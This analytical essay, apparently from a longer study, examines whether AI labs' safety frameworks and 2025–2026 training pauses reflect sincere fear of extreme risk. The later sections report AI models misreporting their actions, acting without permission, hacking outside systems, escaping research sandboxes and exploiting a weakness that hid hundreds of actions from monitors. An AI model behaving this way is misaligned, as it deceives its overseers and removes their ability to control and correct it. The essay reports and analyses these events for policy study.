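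In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky wrote that he had helped with the initial development of such commitments in 2023 and had since focused on private discussion, for instance by encouraging companies to adopt them voluntarily.

Both men almost certainly believed by then that AI posed an extreme risk. In a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, Christiano described how people might gradually lose control of the future as AI systems became better at pursuing goals that only roughly matched what people wanted. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. Karnofsky had long since dropped his early optimism, and in 2022 he published an essay arguing that AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined.

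Both men had close ties to the companies they were trying to persuade. Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Dario Amodei and others, and in 2017 he wrote a paper with Amodei and Shane Legg on training AI from human preferences. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. These ties don't make anyone's fear less sincere, but they mean that Anthropic was judging a proposal from people its leaders already knew. Karnofsky's marriage also gave his family a financial interest in a policy that Anthropic could accept.

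ARC Evals hoped to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If dangerous capabilities were about to appear, a company with such a policy would soon have to improve its protections or stop. If they were decades away, the company would pay for some tests and carry on. Karnofsky made the same argument that October, writing that he was excited about the policies partly because they should also attract people who did not "agree with my estimates about risks". A commenter later quoted the passage back to him under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

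Karnofsky says he did not intend the policies to bring about a large voluntary pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gave three goals: to make companies work urgently on safeguards they would be embarrassed to lack, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He wrote this as an Anthropic employee defending a looser version of its policy, so he had a reason to play down the original promise to stop. But the 2023 post partly supports him, because it suggested that a developer might sometimes keep going if a rival's work posed an unacceptable risk, provided it had tried everything else and told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

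### Anthropic's drafts

In a speech at the British government's AI summit on November 1, 2023, Dario Amodei described how Anthropic wrote its policy (Amodei, 2023, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). He said the idea was "initially suggested by the Alignment Research Center". He spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, wrote several drafts from scratch, and came up with the AI Safety Levels himself. One of his co-founders spent half of their time on it over the same period.

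For Amodei, this comes to roughly 6 to 13 working days. That is a small sacrifice, but more than a chief executive would normally spend on a document meant only for publicity, which he could have left to his policy staff. He said he also made the effort to show employees that the leadership took safety seriously. Like the mission itself, that would have been useful to him whether or not he was sincere.

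Anthropic published the policy on September 19, a week before ARC Evals published its general outline. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, "as well as emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the European Union and the United States. It also consulted Christiano and ARC Evals on its tests for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In its announcement, Anthropic thanked the group for "originating and spearheading" the wider framework (quoted in Hatfield-Dodds, 2023, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy & Long-Term Benefit Trust*).

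The first framework had at least two main authors who feared extreme risk: Christiano, who designed it, and Amodei, who wrote much of the text. The evidence about who wrote the other frameworks is less clear.

### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's choice of leader, Aleksander Madry, had a different background. According to Brady (2023), in *OpenAI unveils plan to mitigate AI risks*, he was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he ran a centre for deployable machine learning. His best-known research was on adversarial examples, which are small changes made to an image or other input so that a model misreads it. Researchers can study this safety problem without holding any view on extinction.

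On October 26, 2023, OpenAI announced that Madry would lead a new team called Preparedness, which would write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". This became the Preparedness Framework. On December 9, when the document was nearly finished, Madry (2023) explained in *Preparedness @ OpenAI* how the company divided up its safety work. One team dealt with people abusing OpenAI's current products. Another, called Superalignment, worried about "bad AIs doing bad things to people". Madry's own team dealt with people using AI to do bad things, now and in the future. He said he was concerned with anything "merely catastrophic" as well as existential risk.

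This division helps explain why most of OpenAI's framework is about misuse. The people at OpenAI most worried about AI itself mostly worked on another team, so the framework could understate how much the company's staff feared extinction. They still had some influence on it. Madry said the whole company had helped shape the framework, or at least the part on decision-making, and it includes thresholds for model autonomy.

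ARC Evals also influenced OpenAI's framework. In its October post, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI listed "autonomous replication and adaptation" among the risks it would track, using ARC Evals' term for the danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* found the finished framework similar in structure to ARC Evals' outline. OpenAI later acknowledged the influence in a 2026 document on how it governs its most advanced models, writing that its approach drew on, among other things, the proposal "first introduced by METR".

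Madry presented the framework as a way to replace speculation with measurement. "We really need to have science," he told Axios on the day it came out (*OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023). People who found the predictions of doom exaggerated and people who found them convincing could both have wanted the framework, because it would test both views.

### Google DeepMind's authors

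Anca Dragan, Helen King and Allan Dafoe signed the announcement of Google DeepMind's framework on May 17, 2024. They may not have drafted the framework itself, but two of them had already written about losing control of AI. In 2016 Dafoe and Stuart Russell published an article defending concern about existential risk from AI, and Dragan co-wrote with Russell and others *The Off-Switch Game*, a mathematical study of when a robot would let a person switch it off.

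The company's researchers had also been working on the idea for at least a year. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper from May 2023, proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities, and for any tendency to use them, before deciding whether to train or release them. Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind led the paper, and his co-authors included Dafoe, Christiano and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. The paper came out about two months before the White House announced any commitments, and a year before Google DeepMind turned the approach into a company policy. The company could have published a policy much sooner if fear of extreme risk had been enough to make it do so.

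### What happened outside the companies

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Legg and Sutskever signed it. The statement is weaker evidence of belief than the early warnings, because governments were by then considering new rules and signing it committed nobody to anything. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites it to support the complaint that advanced AI receives less oversight than other high-risk industries.

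| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 30, 2023 | Company leaders sign the extinction statement |
| About mid-June 2023 | Anthropic starts drafting, if Amodei's three months ended at publication |
| July 21, 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| September 26, 2023 | ARC Evals publishes its outline |
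| October 26, 2023 | OpenAI announces its Preparedness team and promises a policy |
| November 1–2, 2023 | Britain holds its AI summit at Bletchley Park |
| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 21, 2024 | Sixteen companies agree to the Seoul commitments |
| February 3, 2025 | Meta publishes its framework |
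| February 10–11, 2025 | France holds its AI summit in Paris, the deadline set at Seoul |

In the White House commitments, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test their models before release, with attention to biological and cyber risks, self-replication, and societal harms such as bias and discrimination. They also agreed to protect the weights of unreleased models, but they did not agree to set thresholds or to stop development if a model crossed one. When Anthropic pointed out how much its policy overlapped with these commitments, it was referring to the measures it already applied to its current models.

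Before its summit, Britain asked the same companies for something closer to a framework. It requested safety policies covering nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling", and Google DeepMind answered for Google. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* was a guide for people reading the companies' policies, and it left each company to decide which practices applied to it. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had begun to discuss responsible scaling by September 26, when ARC Evals cited one of her speeches and some of her tweets. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, counts the British government among the pioneers of the idea, alongside METR, Christiano and Karnofsky.

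Governments asked for frameworks directly at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) recounts that sixteen companies voluntarily accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, including before and during training where appropriate, and to be open about how they did so. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one.

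### Passages that are hard to explain without belief

The frameworks only partly match what the White House had asked about, which suggests they were not written only in response to its request. Of the risks the White House listed, they cover biological weapons and hacking but set no threshold for bias and discrimination. All three companies also included AI that could speed up AI research, which was not on the White House list.

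Companies want their models to be good at AI research, so restricting that ability in a safety policy makes sense mainly to someone who thinks AI might improve itself faster than people could make it safe. ARC Evals wrote that if a model could cause human extinction, or automate AI research in a way that quickly led there, adequate protection might require scientific advances that could take a long time, and that a policy might commit to an "indefinite pause" until then. Anthropic included autonomous AI research in its early guess at ASL-4, a level it had not yet defined, and described the danger as a malicious AI project obtaining the model.

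Anthropic also set a threshold for an ability it did not yet consider dangerous in itself. A model would reach ASL-3 if it could pass half of a list of tests for autonomous replication. Anthropic wrote that such a model would be unlikely to survive in the real world, or to get past even simple security measures meant to stop it from stealing its own weights. It wanted an early warning because it thought later models might do both. It also raised the worry, probably without any customer or minister asking it to, that a misaligned ASL-4 model might realise it was being tested and hide what it could do.

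However, a company could have copied its autonomy thresholds from the White House, which had already asked for tests of self-replication. The White House's list may have been influenced by ARC Evals, which had tested GPT-4 for similar abilities before OpenAI released it in March 2023. If so, autonomy is in the frameworks because someone feared losing control of AI, though not necessarily anyone at the company that adopted the threshold. The AI research thresholds and the worry about models that hide their abilities are better evidence of what the companies' own authors believed.

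Belief in extreme risk isn't needed to explain OpenAI's threshold for persuasion. When OpenAI held a public contest for examples of catastrophic misuse, about 70% of entrants stressed AI's power to persuade. They raised popular fears about current politics, such as political influence and online radicalisation. The contest was about misuse, though, so we wouldn't expect many entries about AI escaping human control.

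Belief also does not explain what the companies left out. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* suggests that a worried company should announce that it is building something that could cause human extinction, explain why it is doing so anyway, and describe what would make it stop. The first frameworks described, to some extent, what would make the companies stop, but none contained the full admission. A company's lawyers would probably have objected to it. Karnofsky hinted at such pressures in 2024, when he explained that he had written his own example of a commitment so that it would be free of the "commercial, legal, or other objectives" that could affect a corporate policy. The frameworks may therefore express less fear than the people who wrote them felt.

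### Whether they would have appeared without government requests

The companies often described their frameworks as a response to governments. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), made to a US Senate forum on December 6, called OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk "one more way" of meeting the July commitments. But such statements are weak evidence about causes, because companies tend to count work they have already done towards later promises. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) included the framework in its account of how the company was keeping the promises it had made at Bletchley and Seoul. OpenAI had published the framework five months before Seoul, so the Seoul promise can't have caused it.

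If Amodei's three months ended when the policy came out, Anthropic began drafting about five weeks before the White House commitments. It had a policy with thresholds ready more than a month before the Bletchley summit, and the White House hadn't asked for thresholds. Governments were already active, though. The White House had invited Amodei and other chief executives to a meeting in early May, and Britain had announced its summit in early June. Without that government activity, Anthropic might have taken longer, but I would be surprised if it had published nothing, since its chief executive wanted the policy and his friends had designed it.

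OpenAI's timing suggests more outside influence. It announced the Preparedness team on October 26, six days before the summit, and described its safety update as one of its contributions to the event. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* gives the same date for the document OpenAI prepared for the British government. But OpenAI published the framework almost seven weeks after the summit, when no government deadline was approaching, and less than a month after Altman's dismissal and return. By then it had publicly promised a policy, and a competitor already had one. The summit probably explains why OpenAI made that promise in October, but it can't fully explain why OpenAI published the framework in December.

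Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul commitments, and it was less finished than the other two. Karnofsky noted that Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks specified which safeguards went with each danger level, while Google DeepMind's left the company to decide case by case. The company was probably working to a deadline, since it published an incomplete policy just before the summit. Without Seoul, it might have waited until it had worked out the safeguards.

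Competition is another possible cause. Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies tried to match each other's safeguards. In 2026 it claimed that this had worked, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". Google DeepMind took eight months, and Anthropic has an interest in taking the credit. Still, after September 2023 any rival without a policy would have had to explain why, so it had a reason to publish one whatever its leaders believed.

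Belief in extreme risk and government pressure overlap as causes, because the same people were behind some of each. By September 2023 Christiano was on the advisory board of the British government's AI taskforce. Britain then asked companies for policies on scaling, a subject on which he had done much of the original thinking. If nobody had believed in extreme risk, Anthropic would have had less reason to write its policy, and Britain would have been less likely to hold a summit about such risks or to ask about scaling. So belief in extreme risk may have contributed indirectly even to a framework that a company published only because a minister asked for it.

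### Companies without the founding belief

After Seoul, companies with no history of worrying about extinction published frameworks too. *Responsible Scaling Policies*, a list of online posts about such policies, includes a post about Meta's dated February 3, 2025. Meta grew out of a social network, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, dismissed fears of extinction. Amazon and Microsoft published theirs within about a week of Meta's, just before the Paris summit. Some of their staff may have been worried, since Microsoft's Kevin Scott had signed the extinction statement. But none of these companies was founded to protect humanity from AI, and their promise to publish by the Paris summit could explain their timing even if their leaders didn't fear extinction.

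A company can publish a framework without believing in extreme risk. It can even include the thresholds that seemed the clearest signs of that belief in the first frameworks. Amazon set a threshold for automated AI research, and Microsoft set one for advanced autonomy that included AI research, but by 2025 both could find examples in their competitors' policies. Meta covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, roughly what we'd expect from a company that worried about misuse but not about AI itself. The AI research thresholds are therefore good evidence of belief only in the earliest frameworks, written before there were examples to copy.

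California, New York and the European Union have since moved to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A company that publishes one in 2026 may only be complying with the law, so publication is even weaker evidence that it believes in extreme risk.

None of this settles whether anyone would have invented the frameworks without a belief in extreme risk. A company that adopts a design in 2025 doesn't need the motive that led someone else to create it in 2023. To show that the belief was unnecessary, we would need a case in which people who didn't fear extreme risk independently came up with the same kind of policy. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft aren't such cases, because they wrote their frameworks after reading the originals.

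In October 2023, Britain made the same request to seven companies, which is the closest thing to a test of whether belief in extreme risk affected their policies. Anthropic submitted a policy with thresholds and a promise to pause, and OpenAI promised to write a policy. Google DeepMind described some sensible practices without fixed limits. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Inflection mostly described what they already did. The companies whose founders had feared extreme risk generally gave more specific answers, which suggests that belief affected the responses as well as the request.

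The companies also differed in ways other than belief. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most advanced models, or close to it, so they had the most immediate reason to think about dangerous ones. Anthropic had also received months of help from ARC Evals. Inflection fits the belief explanation poorly, because its chief executive, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, had signed the extinction statement.

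People with no interest in AI had already invented most of the frameworks' components, including the biosafety levels that Anthropic adapted. In 2023, Anthropic judged that no existing model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and thresholds for capabilities that don't yet exist mostly interest people who expect those capabilities to arrive. As far as the record shows, the people who thought of writing down such thresholds had been worried about the risks of AI for years. Others, such as an insurer or a regulator, might eventually have done the same, most likely after an accident, and they would probably have started with harms that had already happened.

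## What the companies did when caution was costly

Between 2019 and December 2026, the companies accepted delays of weeks or months out of caution on several occasions, Anthropic more often than the others. They also weakened or failed to keep some of the promises that would have been most burdensome to keep. Most of the evidence about what a company gave up with each choice comes from the company itself.

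### Releases held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so it lost little by waiting. Its stated reasons did not concern extinction, although Alexander describes Amodei, then one of its research leaders, as constantly insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to release.

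In 2022, Anthropic withheld something much more valuable. It wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had trained the first version of Claude that spring and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. Time magazine reported in 2024 that the company had feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had tens of millions of users by the time Claude came out the following March. Anthropic may well have given up first place in the market by waiting.

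Outsiders can't confirm why Anthropic held Claude back, but it published a paper in April 2022 about a chat assistant it had trained, so it clearly had something it could have released. It is less clear how much its leaders thought they were giving up, but it was probably much less than they turned out to give up, since hardly anyone in mid-2022 expected a chatbot to become so popular. Anthropic reversed the decision after ChatGPT came out, explaining that Claude was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use. Someone who fears a race could reasonably do this, since holding back can't prevent a race that has already started, but so would a company that had just watched a rival succeed.

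In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold for help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI models that check conversations and block dangerous ones. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that classifiers made up close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Anthropic kept the safeguards for later models, so the expense continued. But eight days before the release, it had narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process a model's weights. Theft by such employees is among the hardest to prevent, so this is the kind of exception we'd expect if self-interest had distorted the company's beliefs.

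Anthropic probably lost more from its next long delay. It held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei wrote that October that the company had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, quotes this estimate, which nobody outside Anthropic has checked. By 2026, unlike in 2022, the company's leaders knew how much customers would pay for the best model. A firm that feared only the blame for what customers did with Mythos might also have waited, but probably not for four months while its rivals caught up.

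In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal story, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at long tasks, but it misreported its actions more often, started tasks without permission and tried to use outside tools when this might not be safe. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the model didn't quite meet the company's bar.

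People who fear losing control of AI worry about these faults, but businesses don't want an AI agent that lies about its work either, so a purely commercial company might also have cancelled the launch. OpenAI also limited its loss, since it planned to train the same underlying model further and use it for other GPT-6 models. It doesn't seem to have reversed the cancellation.

### The training pauses of 2026

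OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some training twice in the second half of 2026. In the table, reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. Pretraining is the earlier and more expensive stage, in which the model learns from a very large amount of data.

| | What stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks | A serious security incident in July |
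| Anthropic, summer | Some reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by Claude during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | A research model that gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

Kahn (2026) reported the first pause in Fortune on August 18. Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported the second in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Both companies had reason to stop even if nobody there feared extinction. Their agents had got into other organisations' computers, and customers and politicians were paying attention. Mills and Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had previously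 said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safety rules.

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian report on the launch, notes that OpenAI said it was ready to slow down again if it could not ensure enough control and safety. OpenAI kept this promise less than three weeks later, when it began its second pause.

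OpenAI says it used the 11-day pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, moving between systems and reaching the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on October 1. Earlier in the year, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

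### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 12 Amodei went beyond fixing particular faults and argued that the whole industry should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and the July incident had shown that large numbers of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's first policy had used that amount as its threshold for a catastrophe.

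Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and a limit to the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. METR agreed in October to evaluate Anthropic's models and safety practices, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Outside evaluation could embarrass the company and would make later promises easier to check, but it did not slow anything down. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay. The release didn't contradict Amodei, who had written that pacing did not mean halting technical progress.

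The other leaders supported him, which required little of them. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to admit outside evaluators. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk and Hassabis expressed support too, and that readers of the essay were divided between those who saw it as marketing for a share sale and those who thought only a complete stop would be enough. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

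On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months means three, Anthropic risked nearly half of a typical lead.

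The actual loss was probably smaller. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei's admission that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the delay. OpenAI had also stopped some of its own training for about 25 days between the summer and October, so Anthropic was not giving its main rival a full six-week advantage. But Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. If these people stay in their new jobs, they will be away from their old jobs for longer than six weeks.

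Tech Trenches objected that no outsider saw the original date or will see when training begins. Commenters under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, had the same doubt. One wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and was about to use its computing power for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if so, someone at the company would probably expose it. METR's staff may be able to check, though they don't seem to have published anything about the dates.

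The best evidence that the delay was real is Anthropic's share-sale filing of October 26, which disclosed that the company had recently decided to delay pretraining a model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. Companies can face legal action over false statements in such filings, as Tech Trenches acknowledged. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to its business, which suggests that its lawyers, at least, thought it might hurt the business. The filing also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay before it knew how its November 19 sale of shares to the public would go.

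The sale raised $81 billion, the most in history, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason. Investors evidently didn't regard the six-week delay as a great sacrifice. They may have been pleased that the company was protecting its model weights, its most valuable property. A company unconcerned about extinction would also want to stop a competitor from stealing its weights. Amodei's other stated purpose, better alignment, fits more closely with a belief in extreme risk.

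Anthropic adopted another restriction on the same day. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, while Amodei wants Congress to make all companies wait 60 to 90 days. UNN attributed the gap to pressure from investors who want new models quickly. Amodei presented the shorter wait as an experiment that Anthropic might extend. During the wait, staff may still use the new model for alignment and security work, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as such work.

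### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI's clearest failure to put resources into caution involved a promise it made in July 2023. When it announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, it warned that AI much more intelligent than people could lead to human extinction. It promised the team, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". That share could have been worth more than a billion dollars.

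Four people who worked on the team or closely with it later said it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest machines, with the worst chips. Leike complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing her about it because the promise had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes this account, and no outsider has audited the figures.

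The two percentages are shares of different totals. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had in July 2023, while the four people were describing a share of the larger amount it had later. For 1% to 2% of the later total to equal a fifth of the earlier one, OpenAI's computing power would have had to grow 10- to 20-fold in the ten months before it dissolved the team in May 2024, which seems unlikely. OpenAI could also have meant to provide most of the computing power in later years, but it closed the team before then.

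Leike had already taken his concerns to the board. After the release of GPT-4, he emailed several directors that OpenAI had been "going off the rails on its mission" and that it put product and revenue first, improving its models' abilities second, and safety third. He repeated the complaint publicly when he resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic later that month. The email is better evidence than the resignation statement because he wrote it as an OpenAI employee with nothing obvious to gain from complaining, before he worked for a competitor.

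Directors heard of other lapses. Altman told them in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4, but when Helen Toner asked for the documents, she learned that the panel hadn't approved the most controversial ones. An employee told another director that Microsoft had launched an early ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety review. These lapses didn't cause a catastrophe, and people who fear extinction can neglect procedures. But the reviews required few resources compared with a fifth of a company's computing power, and OpenAI and Microsoft didn't reliably carry them out.

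The broken promise doesn't prove that OpenAI's leaders had never feared extinction. In late 2022, Altman privately told a doctoral student that he was increasingly worried about AI with the wrong goals and was thinking of spending a billion dollars on the problem, perhaps as a prize. The student left his studies to join OpenAI. By spring 2023, Altman had stopped mentioning a prize and favored a team inside the company. He gave the same reason for the new plan, but it was easier for OpenAI to afford. Leike later described the 20% promise as "a pretty effective retention tool".

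### Altman's change of tone

Altman also began to describe the danger more mildly. In 2015 he had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In "The Gentle Singularity", a post from June 2025, he wrote that "the takeoff has started", meaning the rapid rise of superhuman AI. He expected people to adapt and "all get better stuff". He still listed alignment as a problem to solve, but his example of misaligned AI was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling.

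He might have changed his mind sincerely. Hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT by then without any disaster on the scale he once feared, and its behavior was easier to shape than that of the single-minded optimiser he had described in 2015. But he conceded that nobody had solved the central problem, and he thought the dangerous period had begun. Those two beliefs would more naturally have made him more worried. An optimistic forecast also suited his company, which needed enormous investments.

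In autumn 2026, after the security incidents, Altman sounded worried again. UA.News reported that a few hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people AI should become. Altman may have responded this way because he was sincerely worried, or because his company had just caused one of the incidents. His public tone has changed too often, and too conveniently, to be good evidence of what he believes.

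### People who gave up jobs and shares

Some employees risked their own money for their beliefs. Kokotajlo expected to lose his $2 million in shares when he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement. Journalists then published the terms of such agreements, and OpenAI announced that it would not take back shares that former employees had already earned. Kokotajlo therefore didn't lose his shares, but his sincerity should be judged by what he expected when he refused. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 80%.

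Alexander lists Coxon among dozens of people who have left AI companies to raise the alarm, and says he likely gave up millions of dollars in shares when he left Anthropic in September 2026. The loss appears to be permanent, though its exact value is unknown. A well-known researcher can usually find another well-paid job, but few people would give up that much money for publicity alone.

These two resignations are stronger evidence that people at the companies believed in extreme risk than anything the companies did, because the men who made the decisions bore the losses themselves. When a chief executive delays a model, shareholders and staff share the loss, and he may recover his part through a better reputation. But both men resigned partly because they thought their employers were taking unacceptable risks, so their departures also count somewhat against the claim that this belief governed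 what the companies did.

### Promises that became conditional

In April 2025, OpenAI loosened its framework so that it could adjust its own requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, ensure that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. These are serious conditions, although OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them. It doesn't seem to have used the clause so far. In 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level, it tightened its controls.

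Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its general promise to pause training whenever safeguards weren't ready. Under version 3 of its policy, it would delay development only if it had a significant lead over its rivals, and only until it either had a strong argument that the risk was under control or had used up that lead.

Anthropic gave several reasons for this. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to study the most advanced models and influence the rest of the industry. Tests for dangerous capabilities had also been less decisive than Anthropic had hoped, and often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. That made it hard to persuade others to act. The strongest security measures it had in mind might be impossible for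 any single company without government help, and governments had done less than it expected.

The evidence about testing and the disappointment with governments were both partly new. But Anthropic already had well-funded rivals when it made the promise in 2023, so it could have made its main argument, that others would carry on, then. The company found that argument decisive only when the promise was more likely to apply to a valuable model. This is close to what the third explanation predicts, that a sincere company will loosen its promises when rivals get close.

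Anthropic still delayed models after it dropped the pledge. It began holding back Mythos in the same month, paused some training that summer and postponed pretraining in November. It may have wanted to be cautious without being obliged to be, which would leave everyone else dependent on the judgment of whoever runs the company. Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalise Anthropic's latest voluntary steps over time, but until he does, the company can abandon them as easily as it abandoned the pledge.

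### Google DeepMind

The equivalent evidence about Google DeepMind is thin. In September 2022 it described a chatbot called Sparrow, and in January 2023 Hassabis told Time that the company was considering a limited release later that year, adding that caution was right. It never released Sparrow to the public. Google had also held back its own chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT appeared. But Google made most of its money from search advertising, and a chatbot that invented facts could have damaged that business, so commercial risk could explain the delay without a fear of extinction. After ChatGPT's success, Google hurried to release a rival.

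Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have announced a training pause like those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 it wrote that its use of its framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, a broader condition than OpenAI's. It also published the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of its main models, several weeks after people could use it, and a group of British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. In September 2026 Google disclosed security incidents from that May only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to KTVU.

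This record looks more like what the interest explanation predicts, but it may be misleading. Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company, so we would be less likely to hear about a delay that its managers agreed on with Google's product teams. Fewer of its former staff have published internal complaints, perhaps because they had less to complain about or are more discreet.

### The argument for continuing to race

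A person who thinks AI might kill everyone could still keep building it, if stopping alone would only hand the work to less careful people. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post illustrated this with rough numbers, supposing an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stops, the chance is 60%. If it continues and has an even chance of building it first, the chance is 70%. On these numbers, a frightened but rational leader would keep going while asking everyone to slow down together.

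This calculation assumes that Anthropic doesn't make the race more dangerous. By competing, though, the company gives its rivals a reason to hurry. If this lowers everyone's chance of success by 10 percentage points, continuing no longer has an advantage, and if it lowers it by 15 points, stopping is better, with a 60% chance of success against 55%. Amodei accepts that there is a real tension, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he thinks Anthropic's influence on other companies more than makes up for this. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

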